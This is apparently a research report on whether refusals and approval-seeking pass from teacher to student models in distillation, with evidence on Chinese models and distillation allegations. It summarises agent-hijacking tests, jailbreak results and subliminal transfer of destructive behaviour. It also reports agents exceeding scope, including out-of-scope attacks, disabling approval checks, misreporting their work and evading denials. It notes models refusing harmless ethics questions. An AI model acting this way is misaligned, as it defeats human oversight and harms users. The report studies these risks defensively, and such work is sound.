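An even smaller intervention can work when the student already refuses most harmful requests. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by adjusting the internal activations of a copy of the student so that it refused every request, including harmless ones. They then trained the student towards this teacher on 100 harmful prompts, restricting the training to 50 tokens closely associated with refusing. Across seven tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the model's general ability was unchanged.

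This method requires access to the teacher's internal states, so an outside distiller couldn't use it with Claude as the teacher. But both methods suggest that refusing is fairly separate from the rest of a model's behaviour, and that a developer can strengthen it without using a better model. If a Chinese company's model doesn't refuse harmful requests, the company probably chose not to put much effort into making it refuse.

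### Subliminal learning

A student model can sometimes pick up a trait that does not appear in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on it. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. If refusals could pass in the same way, a student might inherit them from the teacher's answers to mathematics problems, and filtering those answers would not prevent it.

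The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting point. Suppose that both begin with the same parameters, and that later training has changed the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For a given input, a small change in the parameters changes the model's output by about J times that change, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

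s = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the size of the step. The product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject at all moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at worst leaves it no further away, and traits unrelated to the subject can come along.

When the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to Δ, so the argument no longer holds. In the experiments, the owl preference generally failed to pass between models with different bases. It did pass between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share a starting point.

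DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot pre-train their own base models and do not have access to Claude's starting parameters, so their models are unlikely to inherit Claude's refusals, or any hidden faults, by this route. Traits that appear in the training text can still pass between unrelated models.

### Keeping refusals the student already had

If a developer starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests, distillation may weaken those refusals even when every training example is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect. One of the datasets that weakened refusals was Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, so training on it was a form of distillation.

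A later paper by Qi and other colleagues suggests that this is because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I can't help with that". Nearly all harvested answers start on the task immediately, and a student trained on hundreds of thousands of them becomes more likely to begin that way whatever the request.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. The study compared several kinds of reasoning model with ordinary chat models of the same families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the study's averages for its "distilled" group.

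| Measure | Ordinary chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score under adversarial prompts (higher is safer) | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples that encourage leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |
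| Refusals of questions about events after the training data end | 24.52% | 8.15% |

The distilled models were much easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers and stereotyped people about twice as often, but their toxicity hardly changed and they leaked far less personal data. They also refused nearly a third of harmless questions about right and wrong while complying with most of the adversarial prompts. A model can evidently refuse more often and still be less safe, so a count of refusals alone is a poor measure of safety.

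Another group in the study, models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, did worse in several respects. At least one of them, s1.1, learned from traces that DeepSeek's R1 wrote, so it is also a distilled model in the usual sense. On average, the group refused 82.73% of the harmless ethics questions and had a toxicity score of 41.93%. The choice of examples and training method seems to matter more than whether the text came from a teacher.

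Kini and colleagues suggest that models lose these behaviours when training moves them far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Their figures fit this only loosely. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had a very large divergence on the toxicity prompts, about 357, but the group's toxicity barely rose. Refusals jumped on the harmless ethics questions, where the divergence was only about 27. The researchers describe the measure as a diagnostic and don't claim it shows the cause.

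The fall from 80% to 20% also may not show that the students lost any refusals. The distilled group includes DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, which Kini and colleagues compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model trained to refuse. But DeepSeek lists the student's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model without that chat training. If so, the student never had the chat model's refusals, and its low score shows only that distillation from R1 did not teach it to refuse.

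R1 was not a good teacher of refusals. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on it, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). The experiment with R1 as the teacher therefore can't show what a student would learn from a teacher that resists jailbreaks better.

### How Chinese models perform in tests

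The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI is a technical body with a political mandate, and the commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek results in September 2025 as proof that "American AI dominates". Its tests are still the best public comparison of American and Chinese models because they use the same procedures for both.

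NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement gives no figures for requests without a jailbreak, so it doesn't show how often R1-0528 refused when asked directly.

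CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement doesn't include the underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

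By July 2026 the results were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, the newest model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. For each kind of attack and malicious task, the testers chose the most promising of 31 public hijacking attacks, and none of the chosen attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

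GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request looked. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. It refused none of another ten tasks, which required it to build software exploits as an agent but weren't openly malicious in their wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

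Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to have been more permissive in cyber work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated network. The assessment gave no refusal rate and did not report on biology or hijacking.

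### Why a weak score does not point to distillation

These comparisons partly measure different kinds of safeguard. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their outside checks on, including classifiers where the provider uses them, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such checks. This fairly compares what users can obtain, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without them. But it is a poor test of trained refusals, because a classifier may have stopped some requests that the American model itself would have answered.

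The DeepSeek comparison may have the same problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested the DeepSeek models by running their weights locally. CAISI can't have tested GPT-5 or Opus 4 this way, because their weights are not public, and the services that provide them may add further checks.

Even a clear difference in trained refusals could have several causes. The Chinese developer may have done less refusal training, or reinforcement learning may have weakened the refusals. In Kini and colleagues' study, the models that learned reasoning by reinforcement learning stereotyped people more often than the distilled ones (14.40% against 10.50%) and had a higher toxicity score. At least one of these models, DeepScaleR, began as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student, so the study can't fully separate the effects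 of the two methods. Its figures still suggest that reinforcement learning can make stereotyping and toxicity worse.

The available dates don't allow a check of whether, as one might expect, the companies that harvested most have the least cautious models. The exchanges that Anthropic counted for Zhipu come from June and July 2026, but Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so most of them came too late to affect the model CAISI tested. Isolating the effect of distillation would again require training the same student with and without the harvested answers, this time with equal refusal training for both. Neither CAISI nor Anthropic has published such a test for any of these models.

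GLM-5.2's refusals don't show that distillation preserves safeguards either. Zhipu may have trained them in separately, or the model may have learned some of them from Claude or another teacher. The tests only measure how a model behaves, so they can't establish where it learned to refuse.

### Gaining what the teacher withholds

A teacher's refusal keeps a dangerous answer out of the harvested data, but the student may still acquire the underlying ability. Anthropic's September 2026 claim that general reasoning carries over to dangerous biological and cyber tasks implies this.

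Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that directly relevant answers are still very useful for training. Anthropic says that before GLM 5.3 was released, Zhipu's researchers built security challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable 5. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so the company stopped using it. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If general reasoning had been enough, they would have had little reason to seek cyber answers.

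Withholding answers may therefore have some effect, at least while other providers withhold them too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes a similar argument about Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. Yet it trailed Fable 5 by only five points on Epoch AI's general index. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, and that Claude's classifiers had blocked answers about advanced cyber tasks.

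This is possible, but other explanations also fit. Moonshot may have spent less on cyber training, and the institutes based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also count against this explanation. CAISI found the model about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability, so it was roughly six months behind overall but only four in cyber. If missing cyber answers generally held distilled models back, we would expect GLM-5.2 to be further behind in cyber than overall.

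Zhipu's next model might offer a better test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2%. If Zhipu's newest model builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, as the House committees reported, the company closed a large gap within a few months, while it was allegedly harvesting answers about cybersecurity. That would fit Anthropic's account, but Zhipu could also have closed the gap through reinforcement learning on the same public vulnerabilities, since a program can check whether an exploit works.

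There is less evidence for biology. A program can't check a biological answer in the same way, so a student model has fewer chances to improve without a teacher, and specialized knowledge probably matters more. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 gave more detailed answers than the American models, but CAISI measured only whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

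### Unrestricted for whom?

A distilled model without Claude's refusals can still have other restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek probably wanted them to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic saw only the requests, not the training.

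If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used an American teacher model to make its student model more restricted. Distilling refusals for safety uses the same technique with different training examples.

CAISI measured political restrictions separately in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, by calculating how often the answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. They agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, and 7% in English. The model was even less restricted in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have trained political caution mainly in Chinese, or the model may have absorbed it from Chinese text during pre-training. CAISI's score does not distinguish between these explanations.

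Restrictions of this kind protect the state from its citizens' questions. A model can easily have them without having refusals that protect citizens, such as refusing to help track dissidents, and the reverse is also possible. For example, it might decline to discuss a banned protest with a member of the public and then help a police officer identify the people who attended.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away both its refusals and its political restrictions, so even refusals that a student inherited from Claude would not stop a determined owner. CAISI tested only what people can obtain through prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. Political restrictions therefore mainly limit members of the public who use the model as its developer serves it.

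## Whether asking for human authorization passes from teacher to student

Agent transcripts record how a model worked through a task with tools. A student trained on them can learn to ask for approval, but only if they show the teacher asking. A developer who wants a capable agent has an ordinary reason to discard transcripts in which the teacher asks, because a run that stops for an answer often never finishes. No one seems to have published a test of whether distilled agents keep a teacher's habit of seeking approval. Related experiments show that students can pick up cautious or reckless tendencies from a teacher, and that leading American models do not reliably ask first.

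### Where the approval step sits

An agent that is about to pay an invoice may stop and ask for human authorization because its training made it careful with payments. The agent's request is then part of the transcript, and a student model can learn to reproduce it like any other text the agent wrote.

The agent may instead ask because its instructions tell it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, written rules on when the agent must get the user's approval, for example before making purchases. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without this policy. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. In these tests, Sol's restraint depended heavily on the instructions, while most of Astra's came from training.

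A distiller who writes their own instructions for the teacher can leave out the policy of asking for human authorization, and the transcripts will probably contain fewer requests for it. If the distiller includes the policy and keeps it in the training examples, the student learns to ask when it is told to. The student learns to ask without being told if the distiller deletes the policy from the examples but keeps the teacher's requests.

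The approval step can also be in the software that runs the agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a design for agents that work alongside a user, separately checks each proposed action by asking a model whether it is irreversible or potentially harmful. Sending an email or making a purchase requires approval, an ordinary web search does not, and in doubtful cases the software asks the user. This works even if the agent has no habit of asking. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar check called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe and returns a message to the agent. A transcript may include that message, so a student could learn how to react to a denial, but it would not acquire the program that issues denials.

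A developer could still rebuild the approval software. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) counts lasting transfer of a teacher agent's task-solving knowledge to a student agent as distillation, whatever form it takes. But training on transcripts changes only the student's weights, so the developer would have to add the software separately.

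Finally, approval can depend on a separate command system. For example, a weapon might fire only when an officer's code arrives over a channel the model cannot access. The transcripts might show the model waiting, but training a student on them does not give it the code or the mechanism that blocks firing without it.

### What happens when a developer keeps only completed tasks

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 agent transcripts, the teacher pauses for approval in 600, refuses in 300, and completes the task without asking in the other 9,100. The table shows what the student trains on under different filters. The third row assumes that the teacher completes 540 of the 600 paused tasks after getting approval.

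| What the developer keeps | Transcripts | With a pause | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 600 (6.0%) | 300 (3.0%) |
| Completed tasks, when nobody answers the teacher's questions | 9,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed tasks, when a program answers "yes" to every question | 9,640 | 540 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Everything except refusals | 9,700 | 600 (6.2%) | 0 |

Among tasks that involve a consequential action, the completion filter in the second row keeps only those in which the teacher acted without asking. Suppose there were 1,000 such tasks, and the teacher paused to ask in 600 and went straight ahead in 400. The teacher asked 60% of the time, but the student sees only the 400 cases in which it didn't.

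If requests for authorization are automatically answered "yes", the transcripts keep the requests but contain no examples of a human saying no. The student may learn to ask as a formality and then carry on. The filter in the last row instead leaves the student many examples of asking and none of refusal. A developer could do this deliberately by searching the transcripts for refusals and deleting only those.

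Two common ways of cleaning data would remove pauses for authorization even when someone answers them. One is that a developer might run each task several times and keep the shortest successful run. If the teacher pauses 60% of the time on a task, the chance that it pauses in all of four attempts is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, at least one run has no pause, and if that run succeeds, it is likely to be the shortest.

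A developer might also cut the teacher's request for authorization and the human's approval out of a transcript so that it reads as one uninterrupted task. The student then gets 540 examples of acting without asking where the teacher asked, which is probably worse than having no examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a similar contradiction for refusals. It trains models to answer harmless requests they initially refuse, and examines when this also makes them comply with harmful ones.

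Some evidence suggests that the choice of examples affects agents in this way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. When the records of harmful tasks included only successful runs, the agents became steadily less safe. A different mix of records improved safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. The agents' weights did not change, so fine-tuning could have a larger or smaller effect.

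Reinforcement learning after distillation can remove a habit of asking that the student inherited. Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1 and the agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts. If asking ends the run, acting earns 0.8 on average and asking earns nothing. If a simulated user answers and approves 90% of requests, asking earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, still less than 0.8. Asking earns more only if the developer also subtracts a penalty c whenever the agent does something the user would have rejected. Acting without asking then earns 0.8 − 0.1c, so c must exceed 0.8, which is nearly as large as the reward for completing a task. The developer also has to know which actions the user would have rejected, which takes more work than checking whether a task is finished.

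### Agents fine-tuned on harmless tasks

The most relevant fine-tuning study, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), measures refusals. The researchers trained models on successful examples of harmless web browsing and programming tasks, then gave the resulting agents both harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

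| Model and task type | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.42 → 22.42 | 23.81 → 61.90 | 31.75 → 7.94 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.45 → 16.97 | 26.98 → 53.97 | 3.17 → 4.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.03 → 7.27 | 14.29 → 57.14 | 3.17 → 12.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.77 → 71.77 | 43.38 → 66.06 | 15.17 → 2.60 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.58 → 72.58 | 63.29 → 72.39 | 13.70 → 1.48 |
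| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.16 → 85.48 | 58.33 → 86.02 | 6.02 → 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.12 → 70.16 | 30.09 → 41.96 | 40.05 → 37.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.80 → 83.87 | 50.23 → 77.82 | 19.86 → 3.15 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but lost refusals explain only part of this. GPT-4o-mini kept nearly all its refusals, and Qwen refused more web tasks than before but still completed four times as many harmful ones. Qwen had mostly become better at using a browser. The share of harmful web tasks it neither refused nor completed fell from 83% to 30%. Some differences are also very small. GLM's extra refusals probably amount to one task, since the web figures for harmful tasks are all multiples of 1/63.

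Llama's refusals did collapse, and Hahm and colleagues found that the fine-tuned agent tended to open with an action instead of "I cannot". This fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that refusals depend on the first few words. When Hahm and colleagues put "I can't" at the start of the agent's answers, it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automated search to find better opening phrases, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points and lowered performance by only 1.8%.

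A request for approval would also come before the action, so the same mechanism could plausibly weaken it. Hahm and colleagues did not test this, and none of their measures distinguishes an agent that asks for approval from one that fails or goes off task.

Later work suggests that cleaning the transcripts isn't enough to make the student safe. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers had a model write agent transcripts that included harmful actions, removed those actions and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The misbehaviour still passed to the students. When nobody had prompted for harmful actions, the amount of misbehaviour depended on which model had written the transcripts, so the choice of teacher seems to matter even when its transcripts look harmless.

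### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's tendency to take irreversible actions. They trained the teacher, a Llama model, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as recording the results of a load test. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained the student, a fresh copy of Llama, on the rest.

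They then gave the student ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and let it investigate before acting. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format. Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler version of the test, where the student only had to name its action, three students trained in the same way chose destruction 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time.

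Destroying an ambiguous file without checking is an authorization failure in the ordinary sense. One of the safe options in the simpler test was flagging the item for review, which is close to asking. But Dang and colleagues counted flagging together with archiving, backing up and the other harmless options, so their results don't show how often the student sought a human decision.

Caution also passed to students. A student of the teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of the jobs that required deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions, so this may be ordinary imitation. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, students broke the rule in no more than 3% of cases in nearly every configuration, though the rate was 14.1% in one. The damage was mainly to students' behavior when they had no explicit rule to follow.

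In another of their experiments, they trained a teacher to destroy things only when a certain phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this conditional behaviour. Asking for approval may also fail to transfer, because it is conditional too: a useful agent asks before a payment but not before a search. However, the teacher had learned its rule imperfectly, so the failure may be due to weak training.

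There is also little evidence that hidden transfer of this kind would work from Claude to a Chinese company's model. When the teacher was Llama and the student was Qwen, the average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, though one of the three students ended well below the starting rate. In the Llama experiments, the control students' rates rose by 5.7 and 15.2 points without a destructive teacher. The Qwen result may therefore reflect only the general effect of fine-tuning on short plans. That would fit the earlier finding that hidden traits generally pass only between models with the same starting point.

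A direct test would train copies of one student on transcripts from the same teacher, with the pauses left in for some copies and removed for others. It would then have the students carry out tasks with working tools, because models ask less often when they are acting than when they are judging somebody else's plan. The researchers would have to count:

- how often each student asks before an action that needs approval, and how often it asks needlessly
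- whether it stays within what the human approved
- what it does when the answer is no, or when no answer comes

They would also need to repeat the measurements after reinforcement learning, and without any confirmation policy or approval software that might hide the student's own behavior. Part of the method already exists. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) scores how closely a distilled agent resembles its teacher in when it calls tools and how it recovers from errors, and researchers could score pauses for authorization the same way.

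### Teachers that ask and then go ahead

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from simulated tests of whether OpenAI's models stay within the scope of a security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

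Astra was also the only one of the three that asked for permission. AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), reports that it asked at least once in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, and the test software sent a generic automated message, which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. Astra also did the most unauthorized damage, so counting requests for approval would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

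A company that harvests thousands of transcripts for distillation is unlikely to have a person answer each request for authorization. AISI notes that automated replies are standard in agent testing, and they would be an obvious choice for harvesting too. The transcripts would then show the teacher asking for authorization, receiving a meaningless reply and continuing, and a student could learn that whole sequence.

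Astra went out of scope much less often when its instructions were clear. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's figures from the time of Astra's launch, which were lower than those AISI published later. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might act differently outside one. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was also better than Sol at respecting limits. For example, after Auto-review denied an action, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

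Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it, partly because it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. It also sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying in scope. A distiller who keeps only completed tasks as training data selects for persistence.

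Claude models have had similar failures. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even a student that perfectly copied any of these teachers would not reliably wait for human approval.

### Approval and automated force

If an armed drone or police system asks for human authorization only because its model tends to, replacing the model can remove that safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it. An engineer might switch to a distilled model that scores higher on navigation and target recognition. If the new model's training data was filtered to keep only completed tasks, the data may include no examples of stopping to ask. Tests of mission completion would not reveal the loss and might show an improvement.

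Approval software outside the model still works after such a replacement. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports putting the check there. In its experiments, agents given written procedures that had worked on harmless tasks committed more violations when they received harmful requests. Checking each action before execution reduced the violations and kept the benefit of the procedures.

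Whoever operates the software can switch off its approval check, or set it to approve everything when decisions have to be fast. An agent with enough access may do the same. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for programming work, and Astra turned off the requirement that the helper get approval for each action, without asking the user. A command system that the model can't access prevents the model from doing this, but the state that owns the system can still change the rules.

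The person who approves an action also needs to know what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the exact action as a monitor recorded it, instead of the agent's description, and checking again if the details change. The reviewer should also see the combined effect of earlier steps, since a series of harmless-looking approvals can add up to something they had forbidden. An officer who sees only "engage target 14" can't exercise much judgment, especially if the model sometimes misreports its work.

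Armed forces have their own strong reasons to keep such controls. A weapon that exceeds its orders can kill friendly troops or start a fight that the government wanted to avoid, and commanders answer for what their units do. They may be more careful about this than a software company whose agent mostly edits files. Removing refusals carelessly could also make a model less obedient. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The paper also found that models learn the intended task before this wider misbehaviour develops, so a competent ministry could often avoid it by stopping training early.

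A military that wants a distilled model to ask for human authorization can probably train that behavior back in. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an agent whose rate of valid refusals of fraud requests rose from 12.5% to 79.7% after training on its own failures. The study measured refusals, but a developer could use similar training to make a model ask for approval. A distilled model that has lost its teacher's habit of asking is therefore a poor guide to how a competent army's finished system would behave.

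These reasons for caution don't apply equally to every use. An army may require approval for each strike but see no need for it when the same model compiles lists of protesters, because a mistake there does the army little harm. It also has reason to relax this requirement when an enemy jams its communications or when targets appear faster than officers can review them.

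## The allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

There is fairly good evidence that several Chinese developers collected answers from American models on a large scale, but less evidence about what they did with those answers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the American models and from the US government. They have not published the account records behind it, so outsiders can check very little of it. The accusation that started the dispute, that DeepSeek built its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, remains unproven.

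### The case against DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg had reported at the time that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they believed to have ties to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but neither he nor the two companies published that evidence.

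In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that it was "highly likely" that the company had distilled American models (quoted in Mahmood 2026, testimony to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute). The committee cited a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around its guardrails to extract the models' reasoning, so the conclusion was not independent of the company making the accusation.

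DeepSeek responded to the allegations in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In their replies to the reviewers, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

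DeepSeek's answer is more specific than those of most accused companies, but it concerns only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't rule out the use of Claude or Gemini. DeepSeek could also have used an American model to grade its own model's attempts without copying any reasoning examples. Peer reviewers don't normally audit a company's training data. The best support for DeepSeek's account is still R1-Zero, which learned to reason well through reinforcement learning alone.

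OpenAI renewed the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo that it sent to the House committee and also released publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and hide who sent them. Just Security also quotes OpenAI's claim that the employees wrote code to obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways".

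If OpenAI's description is accurate, it observed accounts, routers and automated collection of its models' outputs. It inferred that the account holders were acting for DeepSeek and that DeepSeek wanted the outputs to train R1's successor. OpenAI has not published the number of requests, their dates, the collected outputs, or anything that links those outputs to a particular DeepSeek model.

The memo also mostly covers conduct after R1's release, so it contains little about how DeepSeek made the original R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, nevertheless treated that question as settled, saying that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

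Chinese models' answers about their own identity are another kind of evidence. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to bypass the self-descriptions the models had been trained to give, then scored how readily each one showed signs of a foreign origin. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, DeepSeek-V3 answered that it was "created by OpenAI", and Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude. Both models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the team's scale.

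Jamestown takes this as proof of distillation, though it accepts that some of the distillation may not have been adversarial. The inference is weak for DeepSeek-V3, because training on ChatGPT text already on the web could lead a model to name OpenAI as its creator. The inference is somewhat stronger for Qwen-Max, since the web contained far fewer conversations with Claude, but the evidence still doesn't show who collected the text or how.

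Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately puts into its model's answers. It would be better evidence than a model misidentifying itself if the government published the test and showed that the pattern could not have come from the public web.

### Anthropic's counts

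Anthropic has published most of the figures in the dispute. It accused three companies in February 2026, wrote a letter about Alibaba in June, and described campaigns by seven companies in September. The February figures cover about 24,000 accounts. All the counts in the table are Anthropic's, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Date of the accusation |
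|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | up to February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | up to February 2026 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | up to February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | up to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
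| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| SenseTime | no total | no period | September 2026 |
| MiniMax | no total | no period | September 2026 |

Adding up the rows could count some exchanges twice, because the June and September figures for Alibaba may overlap. The rows also cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average about 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's 23 million over three months average about 250,000.

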